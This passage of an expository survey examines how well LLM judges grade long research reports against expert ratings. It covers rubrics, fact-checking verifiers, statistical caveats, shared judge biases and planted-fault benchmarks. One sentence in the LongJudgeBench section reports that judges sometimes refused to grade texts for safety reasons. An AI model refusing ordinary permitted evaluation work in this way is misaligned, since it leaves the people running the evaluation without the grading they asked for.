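| Literature coverage | 0.55 | 0.78 | 58.6% | 83.3% |
| Support for claims | 0.44 | 0.87 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.98 | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.97 | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Overall usefulness | 0.47 | 0.97 | 60.6% | 86.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the published correlations that the judge agrees with experts moderately well on literature coverage but struggles with synthesis and structure. The other columns don't support this. On single comparisons, the judge was no better at coverage than at structure. Among AI systems, its ranking was closest to the experts' on structure and furthest on coverage. The leaderboards don't exactly reproduce the published correlations (they give 0.50 for coverage and 0.65 for structure with the human drafts included), so the recalculated figures are approximate. Still, most of the disagreement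 about structure comes from the judge ranking the human drafts eighth out of ten when the experts ranked them first.

Zhao and colleagues think that the judge mistakes the fluency typical of language models for quality. Such a judge could be useful for ranking AI systems against each other and still be wrong about whether any of them writes as well as a person. Their judge also had much less help than DEER's.

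Disagreement among the experts limits what the study can show about some dimensions. Two experts agreed on research suggestions only 55.6% of the time, less often than the judge agreed with an expert, so there may be no settled expert view for a judge to match. But two LLM judges agreed with each other on 74 to 78% of comparisons in every dimension, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the models' shared preferences.

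They also built an improved judge, LitJudge, by adding examples of expert choices to the prompt. For structure, the examples are comparisons between drafts with a similar organisation. For research suggestions, they are gaps in the literature that human authors had identified. The rank correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.65 for structure, from 0.43 to 0.84 for research suggestions and from 0.47 to 0.79 overall. The gain is large, but the examples may mainly have made the judge score human drafts higher. On the published leaderboards, moving the human drafts to first place would by itself raise the correlation for structure from 0.65 to 0.99.

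On the German law exams, by contrast, the judge agreed with the reviewers more on substance than on form, probably because it had a reference solution. Nagl and colleagues had the judge and the reviewers score ten dimensions, with 20 of the 100 points for reaching the correct result and 15 for applying the law to the facts. Agreement was highest on dimensions such as the correct result and the identification of legal issues, and lowest on formal correctness and terminology. On the correct result, agreement was lower for answers written by language models (a correlation of 0.62) than for those written by humans (0.76).

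The low agreement on form may partly be a statistical effect. Formal correctness was worth only 2 points and terminology 3, which left little room for scores to differ. On some dimensions, the judge gave all 15 answers written by language models the same score, which made a correlation impossible to calculate. Removing the three form dimensions (organisation, terminology and formal correctness, worth 10 points in total) did not change the ranking of the 12 systems on either set of exam cases.

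Models and experts can also disagree about style when the rubric's wording doesn't match what the experts care about. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), two models scored news summaries on four criteria. Krippendorff's alpha between the models and experts was 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. The fluency rubric required summaries to have no formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. The models may have marked down nearly every summary for this while the experts ignored it. Such a consistent penalty would be enough to make alpha negative, even if the models could tell fluent sentences from clumsy ones.

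The judges probably could tell more fluent summaries from less fluent ones. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the expert ratings from the judges' internal activations. Its alpha for fluency was 0.56 for one judge and 0.60 for the other. Training on expert ratings also taught the statistical model the experts' standard, but the activations must have contained relevant information that the judges' scores didn't reflect. News summaries are much shorter than research reports, but a badly worded style item could cause the same problem in grading either.

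None of these studies tests whether an LLM judge can grade ethics, because the literature reviews, law exams and news summaries had no ethics dimension.

### Checking facts separately

DEER's judge isn't given the pages that a report cites, so it can't check whether they support the report's claims. A separate program checks this using a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. It splits the report into claims, finds the citations for each one, and compares the claims with the cited pages. It tests only whether a source supports a claim, so a claim that accurately repeats a mistaken source still passes. The program rates the reliability of the sources separately.

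Many claims have no citation because an earlier sentence has one. Suppose the bus report cites a study for how much range batteries lose in winter and then says, without a citation, that most of the loss comes from heating the cabin. The model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the program checks the claim against that sentence's source. The program doesn't check summaries of earlier content, common knowledge, or claims for which it can't find a source.

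Han and colleagues tested this linking on 131 uncited claims. On average, 71% of the citations it found were correct, and it found 74% of the correct citations. With the simpler method of collecting every citation in a small window around the claim, 68% of the citations found were correct, and 80% of the correct ones were found. The linking was therefore slightly more precise but missed more correct citations. The test included only claims that the model had already sorted into the right type, and in a separate test of that sorting, its F1 was only 0.68.

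One measure of information sufficiency is the share of all claims that have a citation, either directly or through an earlier sentence, so claims without a source lower the score. This suits reports that rely on outside evidence, but it penalises a mathematical report that proves its own results, because the steps of an original proof have no source to cite.

To test the verifier, two people labelled 100 claims and settled their disagreements by discussion. The cited sources supported 82 of the 87 usable claims. In the configuration that DEER uses, the verifier was right on 67 of the 87 (77%), with an F1 of 0.87. Always answering "supported" would have been right on 94%, with an F1 of 0.97.

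At most five of the verifier's 20 mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it wrongly rejected at least 15 of the 82 claims that the source did support. On this evidence, a report whose citations were all sound would get at most about 8 out of 10 for factual claims.

Five unsupported claims are too few to show whether the verifier catches errors, so Han and colleagues created more by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers. The verifier judged 88.5% of the claims in this larger set correctly, counting both supported and unsupported ones. The published accuracy and F1 figures fit a set of 182 claims. If it contained the same 82 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones, the verifier caught 92 of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 13 of the supported ones. Always answering "supported" would then be right 45% of the time.

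The verifier can therefore detect a claim that plainly contradicts its source. Real reports also contain subtler faults, such as citing a test of one bus model as evidence about all electric buses. These are probably harder to catch than a reversed statement or a changed number.

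## Agreement with experts on whole reports

Han and colleagues compared DEER's judge with human experts on 45 reports. They chose three tasks from each of five fields, and for each task they randomly picked three reports from those written by five deep research agents. Two subject experts graded each report's overall quality from 1 to 5, and the average of their grades became the reference. Five models then graded the same reports with different amounts of help. The first two columns of figures average the results of the five models, and the last column compares the models with one another.

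| What the judge received | Pearson correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Spearman correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.63 | 68% | 0.58 |
| The five dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.58 |
| The 101 rubric items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.48 |
| Expert guidance without the items | 0.63 | 76% | – |
| Items and guidance (DEER) | 0.73 | 84% | 0.68 |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 79% | – |

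Neither the rubric items nor the guidance did much alone. With the items but no guidance, the correlation with the experts was about the same as with no rubric, and the judges agreed with one another less than when they had only the five dimensions. Han and colleagues intended the items to have the opposite effect. A judge that lacks knowledge of the subject may have to guess what words like "essential" and "adequate" mean for each of 101 items instead of for five dimensions. The guidance supplies that knowledge, but without the items a judge may have no systematic way to turn it into a grade. Together, the items and guidance raised the correlation by about 0.1 and pairwise agreement by eight points.

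The rise in pairwise agreement from 68% to 77% probably overstates how much the judge improved, because the correlation hardly changed. A judge that gives each report a single whole-number score often gives two reports the same score. Han and colleagues count a tie as agreement only if the experts' averages are also tied. Averaging the scores for five dimensions removes most ties, which can raise pairwise agreement even if the judge assesses the reports no better.

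An earlier version of the paper gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judges, which counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Alpha was 0.46 with no rubric, 0.33 with the items and 0.55 with the items and guidance. So even in the best set-up, a report's score depends a good deal on which model grades it.

### How much 45 reports can show

Han and colleagues calculate the correlation with the experts separately for each task, using only three reports, and then average over the 15 tasks. With so few reports, a judge that gave scores at random would still get a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 on about half of the tasks.

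Averaging over tasks helps, but there are only 15. If a judge matched the experts perfectly on one task and then, in another run, ranked its three reports in reverse order, its average would drop by 0.13, which is more than the gain from combining the items with the guidance. Five judges don't provide five times as much evidence, because they all graded the same reports and were compared with the same experts.

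Pairwise agreement is measured on 45 pairs, so the eight-point gain from guidance is only three or four pairs per judge. The gain is plausible because it appears in every measure, including agreement between judges, but its size is very uncertain.

DEER's ten-point scale with five described bands gave 84% pairwise agreement, compared with 81% for a five-point scale with the same bands and 80% for a ten-point scale without the descriptions. These differences amount to one or two pairs, so the same caution applies here.

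Individual judges also differed by only a few pairs. GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 40 of the 45 pairs, and the other four models matched them on 36 to 39. GPT-5.2 also had the highest correlation, at 0.81. Han and colleagues chose it as DEER's judge for these reasons. When five candidates are compared on a small sample, the winner's lead is usually partly due to luck, so GPT-5.2 would probably do slightly worse on new reports.

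The validation also covers less than DEER's leaderboard does. It tests only the five dimensions that the judge grades, not the two information dimensions, which most influence the overall ranking. All 45 reports came from deep research agents, so no expert checked the surprising result that reasoning models without search write better reports than agents that search.

Because the calculation compares reports only within each task, it also doesn't account for how strict the judge is. The results are therefore evidence that the judge can rank reports on the same task sensibly, but not that a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from an expert.

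### Comparing a judge with the average of several experts

DEER's judges agreed with the experts on 84% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. The judges were compared with the average of two experts, whereas each expert was compared with one other expert, so the higher figure is not evidence that the judges are better than the experts.

An average is easier to predict. Suppose an expert's grade consists of the report's real quality plus a personal error, perhaps because the expert was tired or dislikes long introductions. Averaging two grades cancels some of the error. If two experts correlate at 0.81, then under this simple model real quality accounts for 81% of the variance in one expert's grades. A perfect judge would correlate with one expert at √0.81, or 0.90. The share of variance due to real quality rises to

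2 × 0.81 / (1 + 0.81) = 0.895

for the average of the two, so a perfect judge would correlate with the average at √0.895, or 0.95.

A more useful comparison is with a third expert who makes errors as large as the other two. This person would correlate with the average of the others at 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. DEER's judges reached 0.73 on average, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.81. The fair yardstick is therefore higher than the 0.81 that Han and colleagues report between their experts, and the judges fall further below it. (The model assumes large samples, so with three reports per task these figures are only rough.)

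For pairwise agreement, a similar calculation gives about 82% for the third expert. The judges' 84% is still slightly higher, but only by one pair out of 45. Ties may explain the difference, because two people grading from 1 to 5 give equal grades more often than a judge whose score averages many items. On this evidence, DEER's judges order reports about as well as another expert would, but reproduce the sizes of the differences between reports less well.

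A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other by always picking the report most of them prefer. Suppose that on each pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer one report and 30% prefer the other. Two experts picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with a random expert 70% of the time.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested a way of generating unusual research ideas. An automated pipeline turned 40 of the ideas into computer experiments and wrote up the results, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and ten pairs received five votes each. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of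 the time, and the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time.

Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge matches expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. It agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. But the consensus was often weak. The published figures fit only two patterns of votes. In one, the experts were unanimous on three pairs and split three to two on the other seven. In the other, they were unanimous on one pair, split four to one on six, and split three to two on three. A judge that agreed with the majority every time would have matched 72% of the individual votes under the first pattern and 76% under the second.

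The sample is also too small to establish the ten-point difference. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The judge was still probably better than chance on material where the experts often disagreed.

### Using coverage to predict expert grades

Huang and colleagues got higher correlations than DEER by asking the judge a narrower question. Their benchmark, DRBench Pro, measures only how much relevant knowledge a report covers. The rubric items for a task form a tree. Each main branch is a direction of research, and later items on a branch follow on from earlier ones. For a report on electric buses, one branch might run from batteries to cold weather to cabin heating.

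The judge decides whether the report covers each item, and a program turns the verdicts into scores for breadth and depth. The breadth score weights every main branch equally, so a branch with many items doesn't dominate. The depth score gives more credit to a chain that the report follows without gaps, and more weight to the branches the report develops best. The overall score is √(breadth × depth), so a report that is weak on either can't score well.

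Three experts rated 72 reports, written by six agents on 12 tasks, from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. The Spearman correlation between DRBench Pro's scores and the experts' average was 0.777 for breadth, 0.813 for depth and 0.833 overall. When Huang and colleagues simply counted the satisfied items, using the same verdicts, the correlation with the experts' overall ratings was only 0.597.

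How a benchmark combines its verdicts can therefore matter as much as the verdicts themselves. The weights in DeepResearch Bench made almost no difference, but the tree makes larger distinctions. A report that mentions a dozen unconnected facts about electric buses can satisfy as many rubric items as one that properly analyzes batteries and chargers, and experts seem to prefer the second.

However, DRBench Pro's experts were easier to agree with than DEER's. They separately rated breadth and depth, the same qualities the scores measure, which may have led them to judge overall quality in those terms too. Each correlation also uses six reports instead of three, and the reference averages three experts instead of two. The 0.833 correlation therefore doesn't mean that DRBench Pro's judge is better than DEER's.

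A high coverage score is also weak evidence that a report's argument is sound. A report could discuss batteries, cold weather and heating in the right order and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Huang and colleagues also checked single verdicts, comparing three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro F1, at 0.893, and the other two scored 0.865 and 0.840. These figures are well above the 0.72 to 0.76 in ResearchRubrics, probably because the items need less interpretation. For each item, the judge only has to decide whether the report covers a particular relation between two things. When Huang and colleagues kept "partially satisfied" as a separate verdict, macro F1 dropped to 0.806 for Gemini and as low as 0.630 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

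### Judges on other long texts

Results are much less encouraging across a wider range of material. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges, one of them with and without extended reasoning. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains two sets of research reports, along with scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long analyses that have a right answer. The texts average over 9,000 tokens. Each judge worked with a plain prompt, a rubric, a reference text, or both a rubric and a reference text.

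Accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the experts did or, for the analyses, the share of correct verdicts. It averaged 56.4% across all combinations of judge and prompt. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, reached 67.4%.

Chen and colleagues describe the average as only slightly better than the 50% expected from random choices. This is too harsh on some of the judges. A judge was marked wrong if it scored two texts equally when the experts did not, or differently when the experts considered them equal. It was also marked wrong if a text was too long for it or if it refused to grade the text for safety reasons. Random guessing can therefore score below 50% on some of the datasets.

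The two sets of research reports gave very different results. On the first, the 200 Chinese reports that Du and colleagues used to validate DeepResearch Bench, a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. It also nearly eliminated the differences between models, whose accuracy ranged from 38% to 64% with a plain prompt but only from 69% to 72% with a rubric. Even GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, rose from 38% to 69%. Disagreement among the experts limits the accuracy a model can reach on this dataset, and all the models may be close to that limit.

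The other set contains 640 reports in Chinese and English, with their original tables, figures and layout. Here the rubric raised average accuracy only from 42% to 48%. Chen and colleagues suggest that realistic documents and a mixture of languages are harder to judge. The reports may also be closer in quality than those in DeepResearch Bench, which compared four agents that differed much more. Four models wrote reports on each of 40 tasks, using four styles of prompt, which makes 16 reports per task. The published figures fit a comparison of all 120 possible pairs for each task, so one pair in five contains two reports by the same model.

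Length alone doesn't explain the errors. In the set of 640 reports, accuracy with a plain prompt generally fell as the reports got longer, but in the DeepResearch Bench set it was higher for fairly short reports than for either the shortest or the longest.

Much of the problem with the medical reviews came from the order in which the judge saw the two texts. Chen and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning did so on 21%. Choosing the same position both times gives one right answer and one wrong one, which pulls accuracy towards 50%. Average accuracy on the medical reviews was 49.8%.

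Two examples show what LLM judges miss in research reports. In one, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and explained the software in detail, but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the other, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data between programs. The report mainly described a different streaming feature with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

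With expert guidance like DEER's, a judge could catch both faults. One statement could require the report to address the uncertain orientation, which would direct the judge to the few sentences that matter. Another could specify which streaming feature the user meant.

### Single reports and averages over many

A judge that is unreliable on single reports can still rank systems well. Suppose a judge compares reports from two agents and prefers the better agent's report on 60% of questions. Over 100 questions, it has about a 97% chance of preferring the better agent's report more than half the time, if its errors are independent.

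*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) found that an LLM judge agreed with experts more closely on whole systems than on single reports. The study used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions, in which the judge scores each report on whether it covers the necessary points, stays relevant, and supports its claims with suitable citations. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, by overall quality. Kendall's τ between the judge's scores and the experts' rankings was only 0.25 for single reports, but at least 0.40 for whole systems.

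When Hwang and colleagues considered only comparisons on which the experts agreed, τ rose to 0.36 for single reports and at least 0.60 for systems. Some of the judge's apparent errors were therefore on comparisons where the experts themselves disagreed. The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of comparisons, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. As in LongJudgeBench, the experts could award ties, which makes the agreement look worse than it is.

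Averaging over many questions doesn't remove consistent bias, however. If a judge gives higher scores to well-formatted reports, and one agent formats all its reports well, that agent keeps its advantage no matter how many questions there are. A rubric that measures the wrong thing can also correlate highly with expert scores across systems. Agents that cover more of the necessary points may also cite better sources, so a citation score that actually measures coverage could still rank the agents correctly on citations.

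For this reason, Hwang and colleagues recommend asking experts about each quality separately. Experts in their study also flagged irrelevant passages, judged how completely each report answered the question, and checked five to eight central claims against their citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems, but that checking a particular measure requires annotations of that measure.

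They also found that an expert's assessment depends on how well the expert knows the specific question. This is a problem for any study that treats a degree in the right field as sufficient expertise, because an engineer may know a lot about electric motors but very little about bus timetables.

### Why the figures are not interchangeable

The figures from these studies answer different questions, even when they are all called agreement with experts.

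| Study | Material | What the experts did | Judge compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 45 reports by deep research agents | Graded overall quality | Average of two experts | 84% of pairs, r = 0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues | 72 reports by deep research agents | Rated breadth, depth and overall quality | Average of three experts | ρ = 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | 640 research reports in two languages | Graded the reports | Expert grades, with ties counted | 48% of pairs with a rubric |
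| Hwang and colleagues | Answers to questions in computer science | Ranked three reports, with ties allowed | Expert preferences | 52% of comparisons |
| Artiles and colleagues | Write-ups of automated experiments | Chose the better of two reports | Individual experts | 68% of votes |

A judge's agreement rate can change a lot depending on what the judge is compared with. On the same reports, Artiles and colleagues' judge matched 68% of individual votes but 80% of majority verdicts. The second figure is close to the 84% in DEER.

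The mix of reports matters too, because the same judge looks better when a study includes agents of very different quality.

The time experts spend on each report varies just as much. DEER's experts spent an hour and a half on each report, while Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three. An expert with only 15 minutes for a long report may judge it by its structure and fluency, which are also the easiest qualities for an LLM judge to assess. High agreement between the two could then mean that they missed the same mistakes.

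For these reasons, the most informative comparison is between a judge and experts on the same reports. Hwang and colleagues collected such figures from five other benchmarks. In four of them, experts agreed with one another more than the judge agreed with them: OpenScholar (68% versus 50%), ResearchQA (84% versus 75%), DeepResearchGym (a kappa of 0.87 versus 0.72) and ScholarQA-CS2. The judge came out ahead only in DeepResearch Bench. Judges that match or beat the experts, as in DEER, are therefore not the usual result, and some have an advantage because they are compared with an averaged reference.

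### Whether agreement among judges shows that they are right

Expert grades are expensive, so people may instead ask several models to grade a report and trust the result if they agree. If two judges rank the same two reports in opposite orders, and one report really is better, one of the judges must be wrong.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with experts, because the judges may share a bias. Suppose the variance in each judge's scores has three independent sources: 1 unit from the real quality of the reports, 1 unit from a taste for fluent prose that all the judges share, and 0.5 units from the judge's own errors. Any two judges' scores then correlate at 2 / 2.5, or 0.80, but each judge's scores correlate with real quality at 1 / √2.5, or about 0.63.

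Suppose someone rewrites the rubric, and the judges begin to interpret a vague criterion in the same way. If the new interpretation is unrelated to quality, it might turn 0.25 units of individual error into shared error. The correlation between judges then rises to 2.25 / 2.5, or 0.90, so the rubric seems better to anyone who checks only whether the judges agree. But each judge's correlation with real quality is still 0.63.

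Han and Kim (2026) observed something very similar in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They split existing rubrics into small criteria and had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply them. Another model then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement. They gave it the disputed examples and the judges' reasons, but no human grades. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.

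On 400 news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting random criteria barely changed alpha, so it mattered which criteria the model rewrote. But the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's τ, did not improve. It changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any real improvement was probably small.

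The control version agreed slightly better with the experts than the targeted version did, with a τ of 0.516 against 0.494. The same was true on two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue, but none of the three differences was clearly larger than chance. On those two datasets, rewriting the disputed criteria also did not raise agreement between judges by the minimum Han and Kim had set in advance.

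This probably happened because a vague criterion has several possible meanings and the rewriting model picked one, which the judges then followed. Nothing in the procedure made the model more likely to pick the meaning experts had in mind. The texts were much shorter than research reports, and the study has not been repeated on long ones, but the explanation doesn't depend on length.

LLM judges may also share errors when they grade longer texts. On literature reviews, Zhao and colleagues' two LLM judges agreed with each other more often than their main judge agreed with experts. Adding a third judge with the same preferences would have increased agreement among the judges without bringing their verdicts any closer to the experts'.

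Models from the same company may be especially likely to share such preferences. In all three of Han and Kim's datasets, three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did. The groups also differed in model size, so it is unclear how much of the extra agreement comes from shared training.

Clearer instructions made the judges agree more with each other in both studies, but only in DEER did they also raise agreement with the experts. A specialist wrote DEER's guidance, so the judges moved towards a view that other specialists were likely to share, whereas Han and Kim's rewritten criteria contained only what a model could work out from other models' disagreements.

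The method could still save experts' time. The judges' disagreements showed which criteria needed attention, even though the rewriting model couldn't determine which meaning was right. An expert could decide the meaning of those few criteria in far less time than it would take to grade a new set of reports. A second group of experts would then have to grade some reports independently to check that the new wording had moved the judges' grades in the right direction.

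## Accuracy on single rubric items and on planted faults

Overall grades from experts can't show which of a judge's verdicts are wrong. Two studies tested judges in finer detail, and their results seem to contradict each other. Peng and colleagues (June 2026) found that the best LLM judge checks single rubric items about as accurately as trained people do. In *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026), Wang, He and colleagues planted small faults in reports and asked judges to score both the original and altered versions. The best judge scored the original higher less than half the time.

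### Checking one item at a time

RuVerBench, built by Peng and colleagues, has 1,615 rubric items on research reports and 843 on the work of coding agents. The research items come from ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearcherBench, a set of questions from the frontier of AI research. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one item at a time.

Two groups of people labelled every item without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdict. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, including the coding ones, and Peng's team rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. *RubricEval* (2026), an earlier benchmark of this kind for short answers, used mainly automatic labels, which matched people's labels in 85% of a sample of 160. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore have scored only about 85% on it.

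The research reports satisfied 631 items and failed 984. The scores below are balanced accuracy, so random guessing would score 50. Format items concern structure and presentation, number items concern quantities and dates, logic items concern chains of reasoning and causes, and fact items concern claims, evidence and coverage.

| Judge | Format | Numbers | Facts | Logic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
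| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.9 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Average of all 18 judges except Llama | 93.8 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

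Format is the easiest category for most judges, and logic is the hardest. GPT-5.4 is almost as good as Gemini on format but nine points worse on logic, so a judge's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will grade a rubric that is mostly about reasoning.

The human reference score is 94.5, the average of 95.4 for the hired annotators and 93.6 for the internal group. The comparison slightly favours the people, because when both groups gave an item the same label, that label became final. A mistake they shared therefore never counted against them, and a judge that got the item right would have been marked wrong. On the other hand, Gemini's score is the best of 18, which usually involves some luck, and the annotators were trained readers, not specialists in the subjects of the reports. The best judge seems to be about as good as a careful reader at this task.

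These scores are much higher than the macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 that Sharma and colleagues found, although some of the items come from their benchmark. Better models explain part of the difference. But GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from 2025, scored 85.6, so clearer items and more careful labels probably also helped a lot.

### Partial fulfilment and extra requirements

Peng and colleagues read the judges' wrong verdicts and found two main errors. The first is accepting a report that only partly satisfies an item. One item required a table row about a particular study to include the study's title, statistical test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because the row gave the market, period and conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake on an item that required all the information to be dated between 2019 and 2023. It relied on the period the report claimed to cover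 and missed pre-2019 evidence in the text.

The second error is adding a requirement that the item doesn't contain. One report satisfied an item by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the item as failed because the report didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

The judges made both errors even though the prompt told them to reject partial coverage and accept different wording. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16%, which suggests that few items were hard for every judge. On research reports, Gemini and GPT-5.4 were more lenient, while Claude was stricter about facts and formatting. Replacing one judge with another of similar accuracy can therefore still raise or lower every agent's score.

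Weaker judges may barely use the rubric item. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by clinicians, and reversed the meaning of a criterion while keeping the answer the same. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but a great many would have to be faulty to produce figures this low.

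### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tested several ways of running a judge on a fifth of their items, including about 323 on research reports. A flexible prompt stressed that equivalent wording counts. A strict one told the judge to answer no if the report covered the item only implicitly, ambiguously or in part. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy compared with the normal prompt, one item per call, or a single vote.

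| Judge | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt | Two items per call | Three items | Four items | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
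| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +2.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Average | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

The strict prompt should reduce the first kind of error, but four of the six judges did worse with it, perhaps because they also rejected reports that satisfied an item using different wording. Most of the changes are small. With so few items, one wrong verdict moves the score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so a two-point change represents only five to eight verdicts.

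A judge reads much less when it grades several items per call. To apply 26 items to a report of 7,100 tokens, it reads about 185,000 tokens of report with one item per call and about 50,000 with four. Accuracy on research reports fell modestly when items were grouped. Chance probably explains some of the pattern, since there is no obvious reason for three items per call to be worse than four. On the much longer records of coding agents, accuracy often fell by more than 20 points when judges were given four or five items at once.

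DEER's judge seems to score a whole dimension per call, or about 20 items on average. Peng's team didn't test batches that large on research reports, so their results don't show how much accuracy DEER loses by batching.

Repeated votes helped only a little. The judge answers the same question several times, and the majority decides. If a judge is right about an item with probability p each time, and the votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

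p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a judge is right 80% of the time on an item, a majority vote raises its accuracy to 90% with three votes and 94% with five. If it is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 35% with three votes and 32% with five. Voting therefore removes random slips but makes consistent misreadings worse. On the coding items, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes.

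### Faults planted in reports

REFLECT takes the opposite approach to RuVerBench. Each of its 200 pairs contains an existing report by an AI system and a copy in which a language model has damaged one passage. The edits introduce seven kinds of fault, and each edit had to be small and plausible and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

| Fault | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 28 | Cuts the explanation of how an investment model combines market data with an investor's views |
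| Off-topic content | 30 | Turns from whether Ethiopian universities were ready for online teaching to the design of teaching software |
| Wrong citation | 26 | Swaps the citation numbers of two neighbouring claims |
| Missing evidence | 28 | Replaces specific links between development goals with a vague statement that they are connected |
| Fabrication | 29 | Changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound |
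| Poor expression | 30 | Changes "admits" to "admit" after a singular subject |
| Incoherence | 29 | Swaps the recommended methods for two kinds of traffic congestion |

The judge scores the original report and the damaged copy separately on several dimensions, such as relevance and factual accuracy, and a program averages each version's scores. The judge succeeds only if the original gets a strictly higher average. The original may have other faults, but the damaged copy has them too.

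GPT-5.3-Codex did best, succeeding on 95 of the 200 pairs (47.5%), followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 93 (46.5%). The other judges ranged from 43.5% for GPT-5-mini to 4.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 55% of the incoherent reports and 52% of those with wrong citations, missing evidence or fabrications, but only 40% of those with incomplete or off-topic content.

REFLECT also planted faults in records of agents' reasoning and tool use. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning pairs and 54.5% of the tool-use pairs. REFLECT concludes that current judges are unreliable at every level.

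Some of the seven kinds of fault hardly deserve a lower grade, though. A professor who marked a long report on two separate days, once with a grammatical slip and once without it, would probably give it the same grade. A grader can notice swapped citation numbers only by checking the sources. The 47.5% shows that judges overlook many small faults, but REFLECT has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a person who graded the two versions separately would do better.

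### Judging passages instead of whole reports

REFLECT tested whether judges do better when they score a passage instead of the whole report, and when they score several dimensions instead of giving one overall score. The table shows the share of report pairs on which each judge succeeded.

| Judge | Whole report, one score | Whole report, dimensions | Passage, one score | Passage, dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
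| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
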